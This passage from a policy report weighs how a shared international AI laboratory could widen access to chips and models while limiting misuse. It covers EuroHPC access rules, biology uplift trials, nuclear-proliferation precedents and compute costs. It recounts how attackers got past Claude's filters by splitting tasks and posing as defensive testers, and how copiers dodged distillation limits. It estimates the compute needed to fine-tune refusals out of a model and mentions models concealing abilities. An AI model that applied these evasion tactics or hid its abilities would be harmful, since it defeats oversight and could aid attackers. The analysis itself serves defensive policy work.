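CERN keeps these decisions separate, and committees choose its experiments. When the Centre for Future Generations used it as a precedent for an AI laboratory, CERN had 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities.

The CERN for AI blueprint comes closest to this. A programme would start with an open call for proposals or with a topic the laboratory had chosen. The Mission Alignment Board would advise the director of research on the first programmes, and a panel of experts could keep evaluating each one while it ran. This is a good way to choose someone to lead a research programme for five to seven years, but it would be far too slow for a start-up that needs 20 chips for a month.

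The schemes open to the most countries also tend to share the least capable systems. The UN network would accept the Kenyan researcher but offer chips only for small and medium-sized models. Brundage's proposal would eventually serve everyone, mostly with weaker models. The UN AI Advisory Body saw small models as more than a second-best option. Instead of a future in which fewer and fewer corporations build ever larger models, it wanted to encourage one in which many smaller models work together. That would suit the malaria researcher, who needs a specialised model, but would be less useful to the physicist, who wants a general one.

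Ordinary company accounts are the main exception. The ministry could pay for a model close to the best in the world without its government joining anything, because the provider keeps the weights and earns money from each customer. A shared laboratory that ran its own service could presumably be just as open if it had enough chips.

Where applicants live or work often matters more than what they want to do. If the malaria researcher took a job in Rotterdam, the same project would become eligible for EuroHPC's machines. A job in Tunis would make it eligible for some of the older ones, since the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's FAQ lists Tunisia as an eligible country.

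Eligibility also depends on whether a rule is based on an applicant's employer or citizenship. A Chinese physicist with a job at a Warsaw university could apply to EuroHPC, whose published conditions concern the organisation and the employment contract. The same physicist might be unable to work at one of Belfield's secure sites, where citizenship could count. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models was based on citizenship. A shared project that excluded "China" would have to specify whether it meant Chinese employers or Chinese citizens.

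There are decent reasons to decide access by residence. Taxpayers expect some return on their money, a local court can punish a user who breaks the rules, and a user's address is easier to check than their intentions. But residence is a poor guide to danger, and it excludes many people whose work would also benefit the members, as malaria research would benefit Dutch travellers.

### How EuroHPC chooses its users

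EuroHPC had 35 member states in 2024, along with the European Commission and three private associations (Bas and Acelas, 2024, *Compute for Good*). It controls 35% of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50% on its larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

Eligibility depends partly on when EuroHPC bought the machine. Users of machines bought before 2020 can come from the EU or from countries that had joined Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme, which makes 44 countries and territories in all. Users of newer machines must come from the EU or from a country associated with one of two current programmes. British users kept access to several older machines because the Brexit withdrawal agreement preserved their rights under the programme that had paid for those machines.

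**Size and time limits.** A start-up can choose among three kinds of access:

- Playground access is for beginners and small experiments. It lasts one to three months, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises access within two working days, after a check of eligibility and technical needs but no competition.
- Fast Lane access offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.
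- Large Scale access offers more than 50,000 GPU-hours for up to a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Applications close twice a month, and an evaluation follows.

The Fast Lane maximum is equivalent to about 23 chips running continuously for three months. On H100s at 40% of their rough top speed, that comes to 7 × 10²² operations, well under a tenth of MAGIC's limit. The Polish start-up could therefore train its speech model even under MAGIC.

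The vaccine scientist would use a separate call for researchers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) set six deadlines for 2026, the last on 11 December. Successful teams can start within a month of the deadline and keep their computing time for six months.

Computing centres check that a project would run on their machines, and experts judge its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. Under an earlier call, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), two independent experts reviewed each proposal, which could earn up to five points on each criterion. A proposal needed at least three points on every criterion and ten in total.

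Proposals that passed were given computing time in order of arrival, so one with 10 points could beat one with 15 by arriving a day sooner. This mattered because three of the six machines in the 2024 call had only enough time for one standard allocation. The current science call also goes by order of arrival. That makes decisions quick and leaves little room for favouritism, but when time is this scarce, ranking the proposals by score would be better.

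The 2024 call also required the lead researcher's job to last at least three months after the project ended. Someone who applied in April 2024 for a year beginning in June needed a contract running to about September 2025, which many young researchers don't have.

**Reporting.** Users had three months after the project ended to submit a final report. EuroHPC could publish the report and the names of the team a year after the allocation ended. If users failed to report, EuroHPC could bar everyone in their research group from applying again. This penalty is easy to impose and probably effective, since most groups will want more computing time.

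**Ethics checks** are the weakest part. Applicants in 2024 had to promise not to use their results for military purposes, but none of the six steps from application to award was an ethics or biosafety review. The current science call has a stated focus on "ethical" AI, but ethics is not one of its three criteria. The vaccine scientist could honestly promise to do no military work, score well and train a model on data about how viruses escape antibodies. An expert might notice the danger but would have no obvious criterion under which to mark the application down.

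### What the proposals would need to add

| Scheme | What it has for individual users | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI blueprint | Expert panels, fixed programme lengths, evaluations and security tiers | Scored criteria and a quick route for small requests |
| EFAI | Nothing public yet | All five parts |
| Brundage's civilian project | Limited remote use for outsiders | Eligibility rules, criteria, time limits and reporting, with filters undecided |
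| Belfield's allied partnership | Model use for people in member countries | Criteria, time limits, user reports and a check on purpose |
| Forethought's project | Eligibility by country and safety standards for models | Criteria, time limits, user reports and a check on purpose |
| Middle powers' project | Access in proportion to each member's contribution | All five parts for individuals |
| MAGIC | Security checks on its own staff | Any procedure for outside users |
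| UN network and fund | A test of need and local benefit, and monitoring of the fund's impact | A definition of need, a way to rank projects, time limits, user reports and ethics checks on users |
| Company access | Checks on location, identity and purpose, and monitoring | Independent review and deadlines for decisions |

Not every scheme needs all five parts in the same form. Giving one team a chip for a month takes it away from another, so a fair ranking and a firm end date are essential. The check on purpose matters more for a model service, which can answer thousands of people at once. The companies have concentrated on that check, and EuroHPC on the ranking. A laboratory that offered both chips and models would have to rank applicants and check their purposes.

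EFAI could fill most of its gaps before it opens, because its founders have promised time on public computers and EuroHPC already has forms, reviewers and deadlines for sharing such time. Bas and Acelas made a similar proposal in 2024, to use EuroHPC's AI programme to test what a CERN for AI could look like. EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year would cover 2,000 of the largest Fast Lane grants, or 200 if it kept nine-tenths of the hours for its own research.

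Bas and Acelas also wanted the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, to have a reserve of computing time for evaluating them. EFAI could keep a similar reserve for urgent work that can't wait for the next deadline, such as testing a new model or responding to an epidemic. It should also add one question to EuroHPC's form on whether the project could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Most applicants could answer no in a minute, and the vaccine scientist's answer would go to a biosafety expert. EFAI could also offer a few places to researchers from countries outside the scheme at little extra cost, and the Kenyan malaria project would be a good candidate.

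## Whether wider access spreads dangerous capabilities

A safety question on an application form protects people only if applicants who fail it can't easily get the same help elsewhere. At present, they can often open an account with an AI company or download an open-weight model. A shared laboratory should therefore be judged by how much harm its models would add to what other models already make possible, which may be much less than the total harm they could enable.

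### What a shared project would add

Critics of wider access expect it to add a lot of risk, because every new member brings more users to check, more employees who might leak secrets and, if the project licenses its weights, more places they could be stolen from. Supporters reply that a shared service with decent checks would replace looser forms of access and so reduce misuse.

That reply works for only some of the proposals. An attacker will use whichever source has the weakest checks, so opening a strict source stops nobody while lax ones remain. MAGIC would ban the other sources. Forethought's treaty and the later phases of Belfield's partnership would close some of them, at least in member countries. EFAI, the UN network and the middle powers' project would leave every existing source open, so at best they would add no risk.

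Shared-access projects might widen access without spreading dangerous capabilities. If a public laboratory's best model were no better than a free Chinese one, offering it as a service would give an attacker nothing new. The risk would rise if the project offered something scarce, such as a stronger model than the free ones, weaker checks than the companies', free computing time or sensitive data.

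Some developers already test for added risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much an early version of Beam, the company's new model, and Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, helped novices plan a biological weapon on paper. Assessors looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. The trial was too small to give statistically significant results, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. But comparing a new model with an existing one is the right way to test for added risk, and a shared project could run a larger version of the trial before each release.

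This method can miss risk that builds up over many releases, though. If each new model makes an attacker 5% more capable than the last one did, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 15 releases the attacker is about twice as capable. A shared project should also set a fixed limit that doesn't change with what competitors release.

### Where a project can stop misuse

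A project can try to stop misuse when it admits a country, vets a user, monitors requests, protects the weights and decides what to publish.

Membership rules admit or exclude whole countries. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar rule could keep a hostile government out of a shared AI project, but a criminal in a member country would still have access. Ho and colleagues point out that AI products and the damage from their misuse cross borders, so one country's rules may not protect its own people. If each member vetted its own users, every member's safety would depend on the country with the weakest vetting.

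Vetting catches people who have no good reason to request access, but it is less useful against a malicious employee of a real institute. Because the operator sees the user's questions, monitoring can catch that person later, unless they split a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also warns that software built around a model can obtain help that the model alone would refuse to give.

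If vetting and monitoring each missed one attacker in five, and failed independently, together they would miss one in 25. But anyone who steals the weights or downloads a published model avoids both checks. Chatham House also reports a concern that researchers at a central institution might need copies of companies' models for safety testing, and that these copies could spread before anyone had tested them properly.

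| Scheme | Admission of countries | Vetting of users | Monitoring of requests | Protection of weights | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI blueprint | Sponsor, criteria and a vote | Clearances for sensitive work | Possible for models it runs itself | Secure central site, but licensed copies elsewhere | Member governments approve important releases |
| EFAI | EU countries so far | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | "Open science", with no details |
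| Brundage's civilian project | No formal test | Not specified | Undecided | Comes before joint training | Undecided |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Allied democracies | Strict for staff, no rule for customers | Possible with a central service | Meant to withstand attacks by states | Not specified |
| Belfield's chips for inspection | Countries that pass inspection | None | None | A duty of each developer | Outside tests before release |
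| Forethought's project | Members' vote, or good standing for outsiders | No rule for customers | Not specified | Encryption, with a key that needs six of nine founders | A special majority and a safety standard |
| Middle powers' project | Mainly by contribution | None | None | Strongest security for the largest projects | The founders decide |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Strict for staff, no outside users of its models | For any computing time it lends | No internet connection | Safety check first |
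| UN network and fund | Any UN member | By need and public benefit | None | None | None |
| Company access | Supported countries | Identity and purpose, for stronger capabilities | Filters and stored logs | The company's own security | The company, sometimes with the US government |

The coalition plans give the most detail on admission and weights, where the threat is a rival state, and much less on customers. That gap is understandable because most of the plans date from before the best models could help ordinary people do serious damage, but a project starting now would need customer checks from its first day of service. The UN network has the emptiest row, though it also has the least dangerous things to share.

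### Computing time is harder to watch

A laboratory that runs a model for its users can read every question and answer. If it lends them chips instead, it can see who has the account, how many chips a job uses, how long the job runs and how much data goes in and out. It may not see the work itself, because users bring their own programs and may encrypt their files. It may therefore struggle to distinguish a model that designs vaccines from one that designs dangerous pathogens.

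The size of a job isn't a good warning sign either. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text. Suppose someone wanted to fine-tune an open-weight model with 100 billion weights on ten million tokens, to stop it refusing harmful requests:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its approximate top speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so this would take about four chip-hours. The model wouldn't fit on one chip, but several could finish in an afternoon. The job would use less than a ten-thousandth of EuroHPC's largest Fast Lane grant and fall far below every reporting threshold in the proposals.

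However, commercial cloud companies already rent chips to almost anyone who can pay. A public scheme adds risk mainly if it makes the chips free or supplies sensitive data with them. Its operators could also monitor use more closely than a cloud company normally does by asking users to train models through the scheme's own software, which would record the starting model and the type of data. Hospitals with confidential records would need an exception, but a biosafety officer could inspect their projects on site.

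### How much models help with biology

How much these checks matter depends on how much a model helps an attacker. The best evidence is on biology, where researchers have run controlled trials of "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet or the internet plus the best models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

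Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models still seemed to help with parts of the work. People who had them got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

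The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Even if ten people had succeeded with models and only five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial makes a huge effect in 2025 unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many people therefore had a plan that would have failed even with good lab technique, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made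 several of the mistakes in that advice. Repeating the trial with current models would be well worth the money.

Models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, worked either with models or without them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (range 2.63 to 6.87).

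Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups had taken. The experts could use the internet but not AI. The comparison somewhat favored the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a shared service with similar safeguards would have added little to what people could already get in 2025.

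The two studies are consistent if practical skill was the main obstacle, and that obstacle may be shrinking. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed experts. One older model also wrote a working procedure and ran it on a liquid-handling robot in a real laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience is unwise.

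The results have also changed over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects earlier trials. The two from 2024 with published results found no significant benefit, but a later trial found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4. The tasks and participants differ too much to draw a trend line, but if a shared project based its rules on the 2024 results, they would probably be too lax.

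Users with some university training are also a concern for a shared project. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can spot a bad answer. A scientific laboratory would also admit them most readily. A biology degree makes an applicant more likely to have a legitimate project, but it also makes a malicious applicant more likely to succeed, so the laboratory would have to check what each applicant plans to do.

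### Cyberattacks in practice

The gap between a computer test and real harm is much smaller for cyberattacks, because the attacks also take place on computers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level security tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Mythos has since gone well beyond that level.

Attackers have used commercial models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they were doing defensive tests for a security company. The filters failed, but Anthropic detected the activity and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model.

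This case helps to show that a shared service would be safer than open weights if it noticed a pattern of misuse early enough to limit the damage, even if it didn't refuse every bad request. That would take experienced staff on duty every night, and a new public laboratory would have to hire them away from the companies. If it couldn't hire them, it should offer its strongest security capabilities only to a few known defenders.

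### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a service keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's capabilities from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the replies. The second model can learn a good part of the first model's skill this way. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper ones.

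In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes billions of tokens taken in millions of exchanges since late 2024. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

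According to the agencies, the companies got round such restrictions by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and sharing subscriptions among many developers. They spread their requests over several suppliers so that no supplier saw the whole pattern, and switched automatically when one blocked them. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

The advisory gives little of the evidence behind these charges, and some of its dates look odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers described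 it as one factor among several. Some large-scale copying seems very likely, but how much it has contributed to Chinese progress is much less certain.

Copying a model from its output would be cheap even at full price. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2's output, so a billion tokens would cost $40,000, compared with the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run. The copier would still need chips and a good model to start from. The new model might not inherit the original's safeguards, since the copier decides whether to train it to refuse anything. If the copier then published the weights, anyone could download a capability that was originally limited to vetted users.

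Even a large group of well-behaved users in a shared project could contribute to misuse indirectly, if one of them passed on enough answers to improve a free model. The agencies recommend that companies watch for unusually heavy use, share what they learn with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers would be a poor idea in a scientific laboratory, because a researcher wrongly suspected of copying would get corrupted results and might publish them.

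Limiting use would be more honest. If a project allowed each institution a million output tokens a day, anyone who wanted a billion within three months would need the help of about a dozen institutions. A laboratory with a few hundred vetted members could probably notice that, but it would be harder for a company with millions of customers. The limit would inconvenience teams that run AI agents all day, so the laboratory would have to grant exceptions and monitor them.

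### The nuclear record

Governments have shared civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, later under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Political scientists disagree about whether this sharing spread nuclear weapons, partly because they measured different things.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) is a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supported the result with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

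Most of these agreements were between governments, but routing aid through an international agency evidently did not remove the risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the technical aid that the IAEA itself provides, which earlier research had ignored although it is the most widely available kind. They found that countries receiving IAEA help with the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons.

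*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It compares countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, and separately looks at how weapons programmes ended and how the United States responded to them.

| Measure | No power reactor | Power reactor operating or under construction |
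|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The first row, which seems to support Fuhrmann, rests on only about four cases with reactors and eleven without. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, a reactor programme was associated with 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, which was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity was associated with odds seven times as high. In seven of his nine main models, countries with energy programmes or more reactors were less likely to seek weapons. Miller acknowledges that a real effect is hard to detect when events are this rare.

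His explanation for the result is political. A reactor programme attracts spies and inspectors, so other countries are more likely to notice if it turns military. It also depends on foreign fuel and equipment. In 1977 most Taiwanese officials at a meeting on American nuclear demands favoured accepting them, because reactors would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme within a few years. These restraints sometimes failed, and France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while running energy programmes.

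Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a reactor. These countries may have gained knowledge without the scrutiny and dependence that come with a power station. Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation often made it harder for developing countries to build nuclear weapons.

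It is also hard to separate cause from effect in all of these studies, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Miller looked for weapons programmes a year after he measured the reactors, which reduces the problem a little, but governments can plan much further ahead.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of this history for AI is the fuel supply. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor. Most of the others would eventually have had to shut down their reactors if their suppliers had stopped deliveries. A country that uses AI through a shared service depends on its supplier in a similar way, and the operator can also monitor how the country uses the service. A country with its own copy of the weights needs no further deliveries to keep using the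 model. Chips are somewhere between the two, because they keep working but are soon outdated.

Miller's findings are therefore encouraging about model services but provide very little evidence about weights. This is a problem for the middle powers, who want a joint project so that nobody can cut them off. The better the project protected its members from being cut off, the less anyone could do about a member that misused its models. A sensible compromise would be to make the members depend on one another, but allow a member to be cut off only for misuse and only by a large majority.

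Fuhrmann's results are a better guide to training and advice, which give a country skills that nobody can take away. But AI courses teach general skills that hospitals and schools also need, and refusing to offer them would remove most of the value of the UN's plan. It makes more sense to restrict only the few courses that deal directly with attacks or dangerous biology, much as Brown and Kaplow's result suggests taking special care with the nuclear fuel cycle.

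The comparison has clear limits because the nuclear studies cover governments, which need large plants and usually years of work to build a bomb, whereas one person with an account may be able to carry out a cyberattack. A low average rate of misuse is also much less reassuring among 200 million users than among about 200 countries.

### Misuse by member governments

Governments could also misuse shared AI, and vetting users does little to restrain them. A member government would normally vouch for its own institutes, and its security agency would have legitimate defensive work to do. If the agency asked a model to find flaws in widely used software, it could use the results both to repair its own systems and to break into a neighbouring country's.

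ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction for biological weapons. Denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. Deterrence only works if those countries find out about the programme, so the members of a shared project would need some way to see how each of them used it.

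The obvious tool is a shared log of users' questions that auditors from several countries could inspect. Intelligence agencies would strongly object, because their questions would reveal what they were working on. The project could refuse to serve them, or it could give them results instead of access to the model, such as a list of flaws in software that the agencies had shown to be their own. Either would be better than trusting each government's description of itself.

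The project would also need a way to suspend a member quickly. CERN's council could act against Russia by majority vote because Russia was only an observer and no member depended on it. Suspending the country that hosts the data centre or supplies most of the chips would be far harder. In Forethought's project, for example, the founders who most needed protection from American misuse would have to suspend the United States, the majority shareholder.

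Company access has the same weakness, since the home government can give the company orders that other countries may never hear about. A shared project would give more governments a chance to misuse the models, but also a chance to notice misuse by others. The added oversight might well outweigh the added risk if all members used a single service with a common log. If each government held its own licensed copy instead, the other members might learn about misuse only when victims reported it.

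## Whether a shared project could reach the frontier and keep its members

Governments would probably let foreign auditors read their queries only in return for a model they couldn't get elsewhere. A project that trails the frontier has no such model to offer, and its members would soon doubt that it was worth paying for. Staying at the frontier takes a lot of chips, and the proposals differ greatly in how many they would provide.

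### Chips and money

The largest AI data centre by computing power is Colossus 2, in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 1,112,000 H100s and cost $35.8 billion. A site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses now has slightly more electrical capacity, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company filings, and about one in five of its power estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so these comparisons are rough.

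The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch counts them as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.53 each.

EFAI's promised 100 million GPU-hours a year are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, but the Élysée did not specify the type of chip. If they are H100s, EFAI will have about 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If they are GB200s, it will have 2.6%. Even if EFAI also spent its entire first €1 billion on new chips, it would have less than 6%.

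The Centre for Future Generations had something much bigger in mind. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, estimated that a European laboratory would need some 200,000 GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip combines two GPUs, so the total is

200,000 × 2 × 2.53 ≈ 1,010,000 H100-equivalents

or 91% of Colossus 2. They wrote this before the think tank published its full blueprint, and it turned out to be a very good forecast.

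UN News reported in February that the UN fund aims to raise $3 billion. That target is a useful measure of what governments hope to raise for poorer countries, though the fund was never meant to build a frontier cluster. Colossus 2 cost about $32,200 per H100-equivalent, so the whole fund would buy about 93,000 H100-equivalents at that price.

| Project | Calculation | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
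|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, if its chips are H100s | 100 million hours / 8,760 | 11,400 | 1.0% |
| EFAI, if its chips are GB200s | 11,400 × 2.53 | 29,000 | 2.6% |
| UN fund, if it bought nothing else | $3 billion / $32,200 | 93,000 | 8.4% |
| One EU gigafactory, with GB200s | 100,000 × 2.53 | 253,000 | 23% |
| Reddel and Pataki's laboratory | 400,000 × 2.53 | 1,010,000 | 91% |

The cost of Colossus 2 is also more than six times the $5.7 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading cluster of 2026. The €25 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues set aside for data centres (about $28.5 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate) is about five times that projection, but it would pay for only roughly four-fifths of Colossus 2. The laboratory might still manage a frontier training run, because a single run need not use a whole site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor,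 for example, all use Colossus 2.

A bigger difficulty is that the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a laboratory that matched the record on its opening day would have less than a third of the new record a year later. The sites now under construction suggest a slightly slower pace. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which implies a doubling about every ten months. Epoch AI's projections can run high, though. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

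The EU's planned gigafactories would help more than EFAI's hours. The European Commission is offering €10 billion to companies that build seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hopes to attract another €20 billion in private money (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). If all seven used chips like the GB200, together they would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch expects Colossus 2 alone to have by early 2027. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion has actually been committed. Private operators would also want to rent the chips to paying customers, so a shared laboratory could not count on a whole site.

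Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models and are only some months behind the leaders, despite smaller budgets. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei has around 130,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what one gigafactory would have. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and probably learn a good deal from American models' answers, so they draw on more than their own data centres. Still, a shared project with a gigafactory to itself and a very good team could reasonably hope to come within a year of the frontier. But its members could then download a similar model for free.

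### What CERN and ITER cost their members

CERN took almost four and a half years to found. Konrad Seifert's short history of its origins starts with a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, where a French official read out the physicist Louis de Broglie's proposal for a multinational laboratory. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi got UNESCO to support regional laboratories. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in 1952, then took over a year to settle the convention and the finances and most of another year to ratify them.

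The governments had several reasons to pay. Europe's best physicists were leaving for better equipment in the United States, and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi argued that only a monumental project would keep them in Europe. The US government wanted West Germany to work with its neighbours, and Seifert thinks it also hoped that a laboratory without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The British, however, worried about what else the money could fund, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the project was feasible. Seifert describes his account as a patchwork of inferences, so its dates are more reliable than the motives it gives.

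The brain drain is as good an argument for a shared AI laboratory today as it was for CERN, but the American support that CERN had is missing. CERN's founders also kept dangerous technology out of the project by excluding reactors, and nobody has found a way to build a frontier model without dual-use capabilities.

CERN has since kept its costs under reasonable control. When it approved the Large Hadron Collider in the mid-1990s, it expected the accelerator to cost 2.6 billion Swiss francs and to be ready in 2005. A 2001 review raised the estimate by about 480 million francs, or 18%. The machine first ran in September 2008, broke down nine days later and restarted in late 2009. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on it over a decade.

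ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, has gone much worse. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed it in 1985, and seven partners signed the agreement in 2006: the EU, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. They expected it to cost about €5 billion and start up in 2016. By 2024 estimates had passed €20 billion, and the organisation had moved the start of research to 2034. The members contribute largely in components, because each wants contracts for its own industry. Parts from different continents have to fit together to within millimetres, and repairing faulty ones contributed to the latest delay.

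A data centre should be easier to build than either machine. Chatham House points out that chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory can start with a few and add more. Colossus 2 shows how fast a single owner can build when speed is a priority. Land clearing began in February 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and by June 2026 the site had four times as much computing power. The company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A public laboratory could hardly do that. It would also have to follow procurement rules and, in the EU, pay for electricity that can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

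Founding the project is therefore likely to take longer than building it. If governments took as long as they did for CERN, the record size for a single site would grow about 200-fold at the recent pace, and more than 40-fold if it doubled only every ten months. Growth may not continue at either pace for that long, but the treaty would almost certainly specify the wrong number of chips. EFAI's founders avoided most of this delay by starting with seven countries and an existing legal form, which was possible partly because they were asking for very little money.

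CERN and ITER have both lost members. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961 and Spain in 1969, mainly because of the cost, though Spain came back in 1983. The United States dropped out of ITER in the late 1990s when Congress stopped funding it, and rejoined in 2003. Both projects survived because the other members had no comparable machine elsewhere.

Members of a shared AI laboratory could leave and use commercial models instead. The laboratory in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would cost €10 billion to €12 billion a year at first, eight or nine times what CERN's members pay now. Germany covers about a fifth of CERN's budget, and the same share of the AI laboratory's would be more than €2 billion a year. A German finance minister could defend that if the laboratory had the best model in Europe and the Americans were restricting access to theirs, but it would be hard to defend if German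 companies preferred Claude. If Germany left, the other members would each have to pay a quarter more to maintain the budget, which might persuade another country to leave.

Long commitments would protect the laboratory from this but make governments slower to sign. Belfield's plan lets members decide again with each generation of chips, every one to two years, which allows for the uncertainty but gives the staff very little security. A commitment for the life of one set of chips, about four years, seems a sensible compromise. The project should also run its best models as a service, because a member that already holds the weights has less to lose by leaving.

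### Safety and new methods

Supporters of a shared laboratory can reply that it doesn't need the largest models to be useful. Reddel and Pataki suggest that it could quickly overtake companies in trustworthy AI, because they invest far more in making models capable than making them safe. EFAI wants to go beyond large language models altogether.

This is clearly right for some safety research. Research into how a model reaches its answers, or how to stop someone removing its safeguards, needs the weights more than it needs the newest model. Good open-weight models are free, and EFAI's chips would be more than enough for this work. But research into whether the newest models conceal their abilities has to use those models. As Chatham House warns, the laboratory would depend on companies for access to them, and some researchers might not want to work on last year's systems.

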